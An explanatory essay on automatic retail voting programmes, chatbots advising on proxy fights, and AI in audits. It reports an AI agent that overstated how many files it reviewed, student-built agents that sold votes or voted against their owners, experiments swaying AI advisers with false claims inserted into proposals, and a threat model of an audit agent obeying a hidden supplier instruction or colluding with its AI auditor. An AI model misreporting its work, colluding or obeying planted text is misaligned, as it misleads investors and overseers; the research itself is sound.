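The idea is also called "client directed voting" or "advance voting instructions", and the SEC asked for comments on it in 2010 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Skadden Discusses SEC Grant of No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program*). One obstacle was that federal rules generally bar a proxy from covering more than one meeting (GableGotwals, 2025). On 15 September 2025, the SEC's staff told Exxon in a no-action letter that they would not recommend enforcement action if it ran its programme as described. The letter leaves the rules in place, and a company with a different programme can't rely on it.

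The programmes work roughly like this:

1. A shareholder enrols, at no charge. Exxon's programme is also open to people who hold shares through its retirement plans. According to the law firm Sidley (2025), registered investment advisers voting for clients can't join, so a fund manager couldn't sign up its savers' shares.
2. She chooses between two scopes. One covers every matter, and the other leaves out contested director elections and any merger, acquisition or sale of a business that needs shareholders' approval.
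3. The programme votes her shares at each meeting. Tesla's does so as soon as the company files its proxy statement, which is before shareholders receive it, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*.
4. If she disagrees with the board on a proposal, she can override the instruction by voting in the ordinary way.
5. She can leave at any time, also at no charge. Each company reminds participants at least once a year that they are enrolled, and Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025) adds that Exxon sends a further reminder before extraordinary matters.

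The Exxon letter had little immediate effect elsewhere. Skadden's *SEC Grants No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program* (2025) advised other companies to consider talking to the SEC's staff before relying on it, and Hunter reports that such programmes saw little use in the 2026 season. The Tesla letter of 29 September 2026 could change that, because it covers any company that runs a programme on the same terms. Shareholders can join Tesla's programme at any time, not only around a meeting. Tesla also describes "hubs" run by brokers, where an investor could enrol with every participating company at once. An investor with shares in 30 companies could give all 30 boards her votes in a few minutes, probably without considering whether she trusts each of them.

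Goldman got its letter the day before Tesla did. It plans to invite current employees and former partners, who together own more than 7.6% of the bank, to enrol, along with ordinary retail investors. Employees might reasonably wonder whether their bosses will find out if they don't enrol. In the SEC's *The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2026), the staff relied on the bank's assurances that it won't present enrolment as a condition of employment or partnership, that enrolment won't affect pay or promotion, and that it will take reasonable measures against misuse of employees' enrolment status. The last assurance suggests that someone at the bank will be able to see who has enrolled.

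### How enrolment can change a result

Suppose a company has 100 million shares. Individuals own 30 million and vote 9 million of them, or 30%. Institutions own the other 70 million and vote 56 million. On an unpopular pay package, institutions vote 24 million shares for and 32 million against, while individuals vote 6 million for and 3 million against. Now suppose individuals enrol 6 million of their previously unvoted shares, a fifth of all the shares they own, in the company's programme.

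| What happens to the 6 million shares | For, in millions | Against, in millions | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| They go unvoted, as before | 30 | 35 | 46.2% |
| They follow the board | 36 | 35 | 50.7% |
| They split like other individuals' shares | 34 | 37 | 47.9% |

The package now passes, although nobody who considered it has changed their mind. The standing instruction made the difference, not the higher turnout alone, because the package fails in the last row, where turnout is the same as in the second. Support rises a little in the last row because individuals still favour the package by two to one.

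These numbers are invented, and they show an unusual case. The 6 million shares would change the result only if the package's support among the other votes was between about 45% and 50%, and very few pay packages get support in that range. A fifth of individuals' shares is also a lot to enrol. If 4% enrolled, roughly the take-up of Vanguard's voting programme, support would rise only to 47.1%. Enrolment also has less effect when it attracts people who already vote, since most of them back the board anyway. To gain many votes, a company has to reach the people who ignore its letters, and a prompt in a broker's app may do that better than another letter.

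Pay votes are advisory, so the size of a protest can matter even when the package passes. In 2025 about a third of the votes cast at Goldman opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares didn't vote. If all those holders had voted with the board, support would have risen from 67% to 75%. That is an upper limit, because some of them are institutions that can't enrol. But a board may find it easier to ignore opposition from a quarter of the votes than from a third.

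Shareholders could undo some of this by overriding their instructions. In the example, the package would fail again if holders of just over half a million of the enrolled shares, about one in twelve of those shares, voted against it themselves. But a shareholder who enrolled to avoid reading proxy statements has to read one, or at least follow the news, to know that she should override her instruction. At Tesla, her vote is cast before any opponent of the package can reply to the proxy statement. Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* makes a similar point about Exxon's plan, that choosing through inaction lacks the intention behind an ordinary vote.

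Enrolled shares can matter more in a merger vote, because a merger often needs a majority of all shares, not just of the votes cast. Suppose holders of 46 million of the 100 million shares vote for a merger and holders of 19 million vote against. The merger has 71% of the votes cast, but it fails because 46 million is less than half of all shares. The 6 million enrolled shares would be enough to pass it if their owners had chosen the scope that includes mergers.

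Mergers are the best example for the companies, because a shareholder who forgets to vote effectively opposes the merger, whatever she thinks of it. But shareholders can't correct a merger decision the following year. Lambert points out that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, keeps hinting at a merger with SpaceX, his rocket company. He writes that the merger could give Musk much of his $1 trillion pay package without Tesla meeting a single operational goal. If Tesla's board recommended it, the shares enrolled for every matter would automatically be voted in favor.

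### The argument over one-sidedness

Companies say they want higher turnout. The law firm Proskauer explains that brokers have lost much of their freedom to vote the shares of clients who send no instructions. Together with falling retail turnout, this makes it harder for companies with many small shareholders to pass their proposals. Seeking votes also costs money. Tesla says it spent more than $2 million seeking retail votes for its last two annual meetings, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *SEC批准特斯拉自动投票计划 活动人士担忧* (2026). That is a small sum next to Musk's pay package, so the saving is unlikely to be Tesla's main reason for wanting standing instructions.

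The companies also argue that the programmes give retail investors what they want. Exxon says 90% of its retail investors supported the board's recommendations over the previous five years, according to the law firm BCLP (2025). *Retail Voting Programs* (Zaba and Liekefett, 2025) says the programmes expand shareholders' voice and stresses that people join voluntarily and can leave for free. Vlad Tenev, who runs the broker Robinhood, said Tesla's programme "empowers retail investors".

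An investor who trusts a board and has no time to read the proposals can sensibly let it decide, just as she might let a fund manager decide. But most of the participating money at Vanguard follows policies other than the board's, and a programme with only one option can't show how many of its members would have preferred another. Exxon's 90% figure covers only investors who voted, mostly on routine matters, so it is also weak evidence of what the majority who didn't vote would think of a disputed pay package.

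James McRitchie, an investor who has long campaigned through shareholder proposals, called the design "blatantly one-sided". He would rather let investors base standing instructions on their own priorities, such as protecting the climate or limiting executive pay. His objection holds even though joining is voluntary and members can leave, because shareholders who distrust the board have no reason to join. They are as short of time as shareholders who trust the board, but only those who trust it can vote without doing any work. Someone who wants to oppose every pay package above $50 million has to find the ballot and vote each year.

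The programmes can also become part of an election campaign. Tesla's website for its 2026 annual meeting promotes the programme on the same page that urges shareholders to re-elect three directors. Companies routinely campaign for their own nominees, and nothing is improper about that, but a shareholder who enrols because she likes these three is also voting for whomever the board nominates in later years. She can exclude contested elections, but she will still be supporting the board's nominees whenever they run unopposed.

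Other changes at the SEC could increase the programmes' effect. If index funds stop voting, as the December guidance for fund managers allows, each enrolled share will count for more. The September plan to drop the federal rule on shareholder proposals, described in the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), would also give companies more discretion in voting the proxies they hold. This discretion would apply to proposals that shareholders raise at a meeting but that never appeared in the company's proxy materials. Shareholders could refuse to give this authority over their own shares, but if standing instructions came to include it, those who had stopped looking at their ballots would be the least likely to refuse.

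A company could partly answer the objection by publishing two results for every proposal, one with the enrolled shares and one without. In the example, shareholders would see that the pay package passed with 50.7% support but had only 46.2% among those who voted on it directly.

### Whether the instruction could follow an AI adviser

The SEC's staff said in guidance issued on 8 October 2026 that companies don't have to run retail voting programmes, and that those that do needn't offer alternatives to voting with the board, such as voting against it. But a programme may let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations, with what Hunter calls "certain caveats".

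It is unsettled whether that third party could be an AI adviser. Hunter's account doesn't mention any requirement that a human write the recommendations, but it doesn't set out the caveats either, and one of them might exclude software. A firm that publishes the same AI-written recommendations for everyone would probably have the easiest case, because it would resemble an existing proxy adviser. A system that gives each shareholder different advice would resemble one less. The distinction between AI advisers and proxy advisers may be hard to maintain, since proxy advisers are also adopting AI. A shareholder who gave instructions to follow a proxy adviser could end up following a language model without having chosen to.

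An AI adviser would work well with standing instructions. The board's recommendations are in the proxy statement, so Tesla can vote the enrolled shares as soon as it files. A human adviser needs time to read the statement first, whereas a language model could produce recommendations within minutes. A vote cast that early would ignore anything that came out later, so a better programme would have the model check again shortly before the polls close. Standing instructions would also turn the adviser into something close to an AI voting agent, because nobody would consider its recommendations before they became votes.

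AI might also make McRitchie's version practical, though some of his priorities would need it more than others. Ordinary software could apply a ceiling on executive pay once it had the figure, but "Protect the climate" takes judgement. Llama matched ISS much less often where the guidelines called for judgement than where they were firm.

The larger difficulty is that the company decides whether to offer an alternative, and presumably which one. A board has some reason to favor an adviser that won't oppose it. A company could offer its shareholders Qwen3 without guidelines as an independent adviser and, judging by Lee and Souther's test, lose very few votes on shareholder proposals. To prevent this, shareholders would need to be able to choose the adviser themselves.

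Brokers are better placed than companies to offer that choice, since they serve investors in many companies and would run the hubs that Tesla describes. In November 2026, As You Sow, a group that files shareholder proposals, pressed the broker Robinhood to give its customers more voting options (EconoTimes, *As You Sow Presses Robinhood To Expand Proxy Voting Choices*, 2026).

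## Chatbots in contested board elections, and how they can be swayed

An investor whose broker offers only the board's recommendations can already ask a chatbot how to vote. The answer matters most in a contested election, or proxy fight, where an investor who wants the company to change course, called an activist, nominates directors to run against the board's candidates. Both sides spend weeks trying to persuade shareholders. Since about the start of 2023, one "universal" proxy card has listed both sides' candidates, so a shareholder can pick some from each.

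In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati (2026) asked four chatbots for advice on 49 recent contests. All three authors work for Kekst CNC, which sells communications advice to companies, much of it on resisting activist shareholders. Their research partner, Five Blocks, tracks chatbots' answers about its clients, so both firms gain if companies worry about chatbots.

### What the four chatbots recommended

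The contests all went to a vote between 2023 and 2025, and the sample could include campaigns against a merger or other deal. On three days in winter 2026, Estin and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity the same prompt about each contest. They asked each chatbot to act as an analyst advising investors before the vote, to use only information public by a date shortly before the vote, and to answer "Management", "Activist" or "Split" (supporting some candidates from each side), with reasons.

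| | Company | Activist | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 37% | 51% | 12% |
| Claude | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| Perplexity | 41% | 52% | 7% |
| Reported average for the chatbots | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| ISS, three-year average | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Glass Lewis, three-year average | 55% | 42% | 3% |
| Actual results | 59% | 14% | 27% |

The four chatbots' support for the company averages 33%, not 37%, and Estin and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have worked out one overall verdict per contest, since 37% is 18 of 49.

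The paper concludes that AI would tilt proxy fights towards activists, compared with the human advisers. But the 56% and 55% rates at which the two advisers backed the company are averages over proxy fights generally. In the 49 contests in the sample, one adviser backed the company in 50% of its recommendations and the other in only 31%. The chatbots' rate of 37% falls between these, so much of the apparent tilt may come from the choice of contests.

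The chatbots backed companies much less often than shareholders did. This doesn't show the chatbots were wrong, especially since Bakker and colleagues found signs that shareholders approve too many contested management proposals.

Some of the chatbots also had information about the results. A few answers mentioned that the outcome had confirmed the recommendation, even though the prompt gave an earlier date. Companies won most of these contests outright, so hindsight would probably have raised support for the company and can't explain why that support was low. New contests would give a cleaner test, but there are few. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that only one contest at companies worth $250 million or more had gone to a vote by 1 June 2026, while another six had settled.

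The prompt contained no voting policy, so Ervine (2026), in *Proxy Voting*, thinks the results may best indicate what a retail investor would get from a chatbot. She quotes the founder of an AI company, who objects that what matters is whether an AI can follow a particular investor's policy. He has a product to sell, but he's right that we can learn little from these results about a system like JPMorgan's Proxy IQ, which is supposed to work from the firm's own guidelines.

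### Asking again on another day

In 38% of the contests, the same chatbot changed its recommendation at least once over the three days. Estin and colleagues don't make clear whether this is the rate for a typical chatbot or for all four together. If it's for a typical chatbot, the rate is about what coin tosses would produce in half the contests if the chatbot gave the same recommendation every day in the rest, because three tosses include both heads and tails three times out of four.

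An unstable answer does little harm when one small shareholder relies on it, but a fund manager with 5% of the shares could tip a close election with it. The manager might ask once, get confident reasons, and vote without knowing that the chatbot could have answered differently if asked again. Lee and Souther turned off the randomness in the model's output, which makes a test reproducible but also hides which recommendations were close calls.

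Some models vote much more consistently than others. In *Invisible Coalition Partner*, Barmettler (2026) asked models in several languages how they would vote in the same Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 was 98% consistent across languages, while a model from the French company Mistral was 50% consistent. The Mistral model approved 17% of the measures when asked in German and 82% when asked in Romansh.

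### What the chatbots read

Of the sources the chatbots cited, 20% were press releases, 11% were automatic reprints of press releases on other websites, 20% were company websites, 10% were SEC filings, and 6% were leading business media. In *How is AI reshaping shareholder activism communications?* (Giblin, 2026), Capuano puts the share of sources that companies or activists own or control at 50%. Adding the reprints brings it to about 61%. Another 26% of the sources were stock-market websites, some of which also condense releases and filings.

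Voters should read what both the managers and their opponents have written, but a shareholder who uses a chatbot to check on managers gets advice based on little else. A press release reprinted on ten websites can also look like ten sources that agree.

*Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* (2026), a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, predicts that AI will help institutions gather their own evidence, making each side's letters and slide decks less important. The citations support this for slide decks, which the chatbots almost never cited directly. But the prediction looks wrong for letters, at least for public chatbots, because press releases containing letters or other statements about the fight made up 27% of all sources.

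The chatbots also relied on the human advisers. They cited support from ISS or Glass Lewis in 71% of the answers that favoured the company and 58% of those that favoured the activist. Answers favouring the activist cited only one reason more often, a poor share price or shareholder return, at 73%. An investor who drops ISS for a chatbot may therefore still get ISS's opinion. The advisers' full reports are mostly behind a paywall, and Estin and colleagues urge each side to publicise favourable recommendations in press releases, so the chatbot's source may be a press release from the side the adviser favoured.

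If many investors stopped paying the advisers, the chatbots could lose one of their main inputs. We don't know how well they would do without it, but repeating the experiment with the advisers' verdicts removed from everything the chatbots read could show this.

A study of politics found something similar. During Japan's February 2026 election, five AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party in response to left-leaning views. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes this to the sources the models could access.

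### Hall's experiment with altered proposals

Kekst's campaigns try to sway chatbots by publishing more and clearer material. Andrew Hall, the Stanford political scientist who wrote *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, tried tampering with the proposal itself. His personal delegate had opposed the Microsoft proposal, which asked for a report on human-rights risks. When he added false claims about who supported the proposal, the delegate switched to "For", although the request was unchanged. Working out how to do this took him about ten minutes.

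Hall also built an imitation of ISS by giving Claude Sonnet 4 a prompt that set out ISS's principles. It agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 real shareholder proposals, compared with 75% for Llama in Lee and Souther's test of 4,566. The 90% is weaker evidence than it seems, because in such a small sample it means at most three disagreements, and Hall apparently adjusted the prompt until it did well on those same 35 proposals. The rate also depended on the prompt's exact wording, so a fund that wrote its own prompt might not do as well.

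The imitation of ISS was much harder to sway than the same kind of model without ISS's principles, which changed its recommendations in response to various rewordings. Hall still reversed the imitation's recommendation on one proposal, about Disney's diversity programmes, by adding a section to the proposal's text. He admits that the section would look out of place in a real proposal, and a company that opposed the proposal would have good reason to point this out.

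Hall reports one reversal for each system, which shows that manipulation can work but not how often. The difference between the two models may be the more useful result. Guidelines didn't bring Llama's choices closer to ISS's recommendations, but they might still be worth including if they make a model harder to manipulate.

### Whether newer models resist better

Hall writes that recent models often notice and object to the kind of tampering he used on his delegate, and that older models were far more vulnerable. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) ran a larger test of a simpler form of influence. They used 8,868 reports by stock analysts, each of which opened by rating a company "bullish", "neutral" or "bearish", and replaced the rating with a false one, changing nothing else. They then asked 19 models to read the report and give their own rating.

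A model might have reached the false rating on its own, so the raw figures need a baseline. Hu and Zhao also ran the test with the rating removed. GPT-5 then agreed with the analyst's real rating 87% of the time, so it could have given the false one in at most 13% of cases. When it saw the false rating, it gave the same rating 34% of the time. The false rating therefore changed its answer in at least 21% of cases.

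| Model | Gave the false rating after seeing it | Most it could have given it unprompted | Smallest possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 11% | 38 points |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 13% | 21 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46% | 9% | 37 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 36% | 21% | 15 points |

The newer model from each company did better, though Haiku is also smaller than Sonnet, so age may not be the only reason. All four models are now old, and today's may do better still. But even GPT-5 followed a single false sentence in a third of cases, although pages of analysis contradicted it. A chatbot that gives this much weight to a stated verdict could also be swayed by a false claim that ISS supports a proposal.

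Hu and Zhao removed every sentence that contained strongly opinionated words. This made most of the open models 2 to 4 percentage points better at predicting how the shares would do, but had less effect on GPT-5. None of the models predicted well, as the best scored 38% and always answering "neutral" would have scored 40%. The test is therefore better evidence about influence than about how to give good advice. Removing opinions would also be awkward in a proxy fight, where most of what either side publishes is opinion.

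### Companies already write for AI readers

Companies were adjusting their language for software long before chatbots. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial documents, and investors' programs could use the list to score filings. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* found that companies expecting many machine readers then avoided those words more than words that only ordinary dictionaries count as negative.

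Companies now have more reason to try to influence what chatbots say about them. PwC's *When AI becomes the reader* (2026) reports that 62% of investors use AI to analyse filings and earnings calls. PwC advises companies to test how AI will interpret a report and revise it before publication. TSX, which runs the Toronto Stock Exchange, tells listed companies that how they write press releases "will determine how AI describes your company tomorrow". The exchange operator Euronext also promotes "generative engine optimisation" for investor relations, which means finding out what chatbots tell investors about a company and, where possible, shaping it.

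Much of the advice is harmless or even helpful. In *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026), DFIN, a firm that helps companies prepare filings, recommends clear headings, consistent terms and less promotional language in documents such as the proxy statement. All of these would help human readers. Capuano's advice in Giblin is more worrying. Besides recommending more bullet points, he thinks companies may need to be "almost constantly churning out materials", because a chatbot's answer can change from one day to the next. Estin and colleagues found no sign of a limit on how many press releases the chatbots would take in, and suggest studying whether each side should publish more of them.

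Publishing more is easy when AI does the writing. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI-generated text in June 2026, about double the share a year earlier. Aerts writes for Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, and not all of those releases were meant for AI readers. Still, a chatbot advising on a proxy fight may often be reading text written by another model.

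Companies can also influence AI readers by leaving things out. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu models a company deciding whether to disclose information when its investors rely on AI that sometimes makes things up. If the company stays silent, the AI may invent a figure, so investors can't easily tell that the company withheld anything. If the company discloses mildly good news, investors discount it because the AI might have invented it. Both effects give companies a reason to stay silent, and companies whose investors relied more on AI did reduce their voluntary disclosure after ChatGPT's launch.

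A fund could limit its AI adviser to official filings. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, found that this made chatbots' stock forecasts more accurate. This limit would keep out reprints and stock-picking websites, but it would still let in the company's own filings, which management writes. Checking that the model has found the right facts isn't enough either. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) points out that a model can locate a footnote when asked about it and still not use it when making a judgement.

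### Writing for a few dominant models

Hall expects people to start writing proposals for the AI models that read them, much as they write websites for search engines. He imagines a market five years from now in which three AI systems control 80% of proxy votes. A company or activist could then study the three systems and adjust its text until they gave the answer it wanted, instead of having to persuade millions of shareholders. In his words, an "algorithmic oligopoly" would replace the human duopoly of ISS and Glass Lewis.

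His numbers are guesses, but the worry is reasonable. Estin and colleagues think most small and midsize institutions can't afford to build their own system, and that many of those that want help from AI will use public chatbots instead. They also expect large managers to build their systems on the major existing models. The four chatbots in their study differed a good deal, which makes it harder to sway them all with one text, but testing a text on four chatbots is still far easier than lobbying thousands of investors.

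A campaign can also test many drafts of its argument on a public chatbot in private, then publish the one that works best. To win ISS's support, it has to present its case to analysts, who may remember a clumsy attempt to mislead them. A fund manager can make this testing harder by keeping its chatbot's instructions secret, as JPMorgan has done with Proxy IQ, but then savers can't check the instructions either. As a compromise, it could publish them after the voting season, though a campaign could still learn from the previous year's instructions.

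Hall proposes several remedies:

- Funds should write detailed instructions that direct the model to what a proposal would require of the company, and away from claims about who supports it.
- They should treat AI as one adviser among several and not let it vote unsupervised.
- AI companies should keep improving their defences against manipulation, and warn users when small changes in a proposal's wording would reverse the recommendation.
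- They should offer models with a range of political outlooks, so that users can choose one that suits them.

The warning about wording looks the most practical, and a fund needn't wait for AI companies to provide one. The fund could run each important proposal several times, with the arguments reworded and the endorsements removed, and have a person read any proposal on which the answers differ. This wouldn't catch an argument that sways the model in every version. Using a range of models would help less if they all relied on the same press releases.

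In a later experiment that supports his advice about supervision, Hall had a class of 30 Stanford students build AI agents to represent them in a simulated legislature. Poets&Quants for Execs' *Training AI To Govern For Us* describes one agent that sold its vote on every proposal and another that voted against its owner's preference.

A fund's staff can supervise its AI in contested elections because there are so few of them. A fund with shares in a thousand companies might face a handful in a year, and its staff could read both sides' letters. According to Capuano, institutions already use AI mostly for clearer cases, while human advisers remain prominent in contested ones. The thousands of ordinary ballots are harder to protect because nobody plans to read them.

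## AI auditors that check a company's accounts

An auditor is supposed to check a company's figures, which proxy advisers and chatbots mostly take as given. Once a year, an outside accounting firm examines the company's financial statements and the records behind them. It then signs an opinion on whether the statements are free of material misstatements, meaning errors or fraud large enough to affect an investor's decisions. Audit firms now use AI for some of this work.

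### Who hires the auditor

At a large American company, an audit committee of independent directors chooses the auditor and agrees on the fee, which the company pays. Shareholders usually vote on the choice and nearly always ratify it. The auditor works for the shareholders' benefit, but its income depends on the directors who approve the accounts. An auditor that rejects a profit figure may lose the client, and the shareholders may never learn of the dispute.

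Regulators try to limit this conflict of interest. In Britain the four largest firms have agreed to run their audit practices separately from their other businesses, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspects a sample of audits each year. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports problems in 36% of the inspections that covered ethics and independence, down from 53%, though these percentages represent only five and eight findings. Inspectors also often found that auditors had not challenged management's assumptions enough. AI may help an auditor spot a doubtful assumption, but a partner at the firm still has to confront the client about it.

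### What AI adds to an audit

Auditors have traditionally relied on samples. Suppose a company records one million journal entries (the basic records of its transactions) in a year and 100 of them are fraudulent. A random sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including even one fraudulent entry. Auditors improve their odds by picking out large or unusual entries, but software can examine all one million. According to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), audit firms have begun using machine learning to look for unusual patterns across all of a company's journal entries.

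Language models can also read contracts. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes a hypothetical tool that helps an auditor check whether a company has recorded revenue correctly:

1. The tool splits each contract into labelled passages.
2. A language model extracts terms that may signal risk, such as bonuses, refunds or an unusually long duration.
3. The model assesses the terms that need judgement, such as whether the company has separate obligations under the contract.
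4. A calculator turns the results into a risk score, and the auditor tests every contract above a threshold.

Nobody reviews the scores contract by contract, so if the model misreads a risky contract, the auditor may never look at it. The FRC's example relies on testing the tool beforehand and on auditors staying alert for signs that it has gone wrong. Auditors could also read a random sample of low-scoring contracts, which would show more directly what the tool misses. In another example from the guidance, a model summarises the minutes of board meetings and the auditor also reads the minutes, which is safer but saves less time.

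The guidance also warns that testing everything may reveal less about each item than a traditional test. An auditor who samples an invoice can trace it to a delivery note and a bank payment, but a model that scores a million entries may show only which ones look odd.

Software can check entries continuously instead of months after the year ends. This could catch a fraud in its first week. But if managers see every flag straight away, a dishonest manager can learn which entries avoid being flagged.

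### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a detector examines the same million entries, catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

| | Entries | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 | 989,911 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is real. At 15 minutes each, the flags would take about 2,500 hours to check, which is more than a year's work for one person. The first 100 flags that staff check also have a 40% chance of all being false alarms, and staff may then check the next one less carefully. Continuous checking would spread the work over the year, at about 28 flags a day, with a real one around every four days.

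Even if the detector caught all 100 fraudulent entries, 99% of its flags would still be false. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.01% of honest entries, it would raise about 190 flags, and nearly half would be correct.

The auditor doesn't have to find every fraudulent entry, because a single entry can expose a whole scheme. If a scheme involves ten entries and the detector flags nine of them, an auditor who checks a random 5% of all flags has a 37% chance of finding at least one.

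In *AuditCopilot*, Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could reduce false alarms. They gave several models 5,000 simulated journal entries, 50 of them anomalous, and asked for a verdict and an explanation for each. They compared the models with the rule-based tests that auditors normally use and with Isolation Forest, an older algorithm that flags records unlike the rest.

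| Method | Anomalies found, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 4,950 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tests | 50 | 942 | 19% |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 3.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 9.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 1.4% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 0.24% |

Mistral 8B did very well, since 48 of the 60 entries it flagged were anomalous. But one entry in 100 was anomalous in this test, compared with one in 10,000 in the example above. If Mistral 8B had the same error rates on the million entries in that example, it would raise about 2,400 false alarms and find 96 frauds, so only 4% of its flags would be correct. A larger Mistral model raised 711 false alarms in the test, so a firm can't assume that a bigger model will do better.

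Kadir and colleagues also used a real company's ledger, but nobody had recorded which entries were anomalous. They labelled the entries using the rule-based tests, so a model that found a fraud the rules had missed would have been marked wrong. On this ledger, Gemma 7B raised 32 false alarms when its prompt included Isolation Forest's results and 1,973 when it didn't. The language model therefore seems more useful for filtering the older algorithm's flags than for replacing it. But when filtering, Gemma missed 73 of the 329 anomalies, whereas Isolation Forest alone missed 14.

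### Frauds that leave no strange entry

A manager can inflate profits by recording a sale a few months early or by overestimating how many customers will pay. Each entry may look normal and have the right paperwork. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests built from SEC enforcement cases against 84 companies. In 74% of its 295 examples, the main method was manipulating an estimate or the timing of revenue.

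The hardest test used 294 misleading passages from company filings and measured how many each model classified as misleading. GPT-5.5 caught 4.1% of them, and the best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, caught 24.5%. Because the test included only misleading passages, a program that classified every passage as misleading would have scored 100%, and the test doesn't measure how often a model would wrongly flag an honest company.

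The models saw only the passage, and a human expert might not have spotted much from it either. In another test, they saw the original figures, the corrected figures and management's explanation, and they called the explanation misleading in at least 97% of 34 cases. "Misleading" was again the right answer in every case. The models were also given the corrected figures, which an auditor would have to work out herself.

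Human auditors have trouble with estimates too. The FRC found problems in 49% of the inspections that covered impairment, the judgement about whether an asset is still worth the amount recorded in the accounts. Inspectors looked at journal entry testing more often than most other areas, but it isn't among the areas with the most significant findings. Scanning journal entries with AI may therefore mostly improve a part of the audit that was already going fairly well.

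### Whether an AI agent finishes the job

An AI agent can carry out a series of audit steps by itself. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested agents on simulated audits and found them much faster than human auditors. But the agents' workpapers, the documents that record what an auditor checked and found, were not consistently good enough to support a conclusion without corrections.

Agents are also inconsistent at accounting itself. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of experts' criteria on a typical attempt, the best of the nine models tested. Even with eight tries at each task, no model fully solved more than 21.5% of the tasks. Anthropic has since released a newer version of Fable, which may do better.

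An agent may also claim to have checked more than it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 had to review 100 files for security problems. It opened 41 of them, found none of the four planted defects and overstated its work in its report. In another run, GPT-5.6-luna opened all 100 files and found all four defects. These are hand-picked examples from software, so they don't show how often agents would do this with accounts. But a firm that promises to test every transaction shouldn't rely on an agent's claim to have tested them all. Ordinary software could instead feed the entries to the model one at a time and count them.

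### What the large firms use

The FRC's 2025 review of Britain's six largest audit firms, which drew on answers they gave in 2024, found that none formally measured how its automated tools affected audit quality. When the firms monitored a tool at all, they mainly counted how many teams used it, typically for licensing. Only two stated a tool's limitations on the form that certified it for use, while the others left this to training and guidance.

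According to the FRC, auditors were increasingly using AI by July 2026 to score transactions for risk or match them to evidence. Its inspectors saw only limited use of generative AI on audits, but some firms had begun using it to carry out procedures and write up the results. The FRC expects firms to start using AI agents soon and plans to review how the largest firms control generative AI. It rated 79% of the audits it inspected as good or needing only limited improvements, the same as the year before, but too many other things affect that figure for it to be strong evidence of AI's effect on audit quality.

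The audit firms sound more enthusiastic. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) reports that PwC and Deloitte are adopting agents for tasks such as analysing financial statements. KPMG's British firm wants every auditor to use AI on every audit, according to a press report on the accountancy website caalley. In the same report, a KPMG executive called measuring the tools' effect a "subjective matter". The effect is hard to measure on real audits because nobody knows how many frauds they missed, but KPMG could plant 100 errors in a copy of a client's ledger and compare how many its staff find with and without the tool.

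American rules on these tools have only just taken effect. The country's audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), amended two of its standards to cover software that analyses electronic data. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For most companies, the first accounts audited under the new rules will be those for 2026, which auditors will mostly sign in early 2027.

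In *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities*, the PCAOB's then chair warned that auditors may miss misstatements if they don't properly investigate items the software has identified. This makes false alarms more burdensome, since a firm whose detector raises 10,000 flags may have to explain to an inspector why it dismissed most of them. Williams also saw a risk that auditors unsure of the rules would avoid such software even where it works better.

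### When AI also keeps the books

The FRC says companies' own use of advanced technology has had minimal impact on audits so far. If an AI system kept the books, it could save the document and the reasoning behind every entry, and the auditor could search all these records without interviewing anyone. But the records would come from the system being audited or the company that runs it. An auditor can test every entry in a ledger and still miss a fraud that the ledger doesn't record.

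*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) works through the example of an AI agent that compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery records and reports any mismatches. It considers four things that could go wrong:

- A supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the agent suppresses a mismatch.
- Someone submits the same invoice twice with different payment details.
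- An employee later edits the log of mismatches.
- The agent and the AI that audits it secretly cooperate to hide a problem.

Suppose the company's internal auditors check the agent with a second one from the same model family, using logs from the first agent's provider. The paper grades this arrangement zero for independence, even though it involves a real audit team and a second agent. A better arrangement uses another vendor's model, separate tools and a log that reveals tampering. The hidden instruction could still fool both models, but that is less likely when they differ. The paper reaches these conclusions by analysis and didn't test them experimentally.

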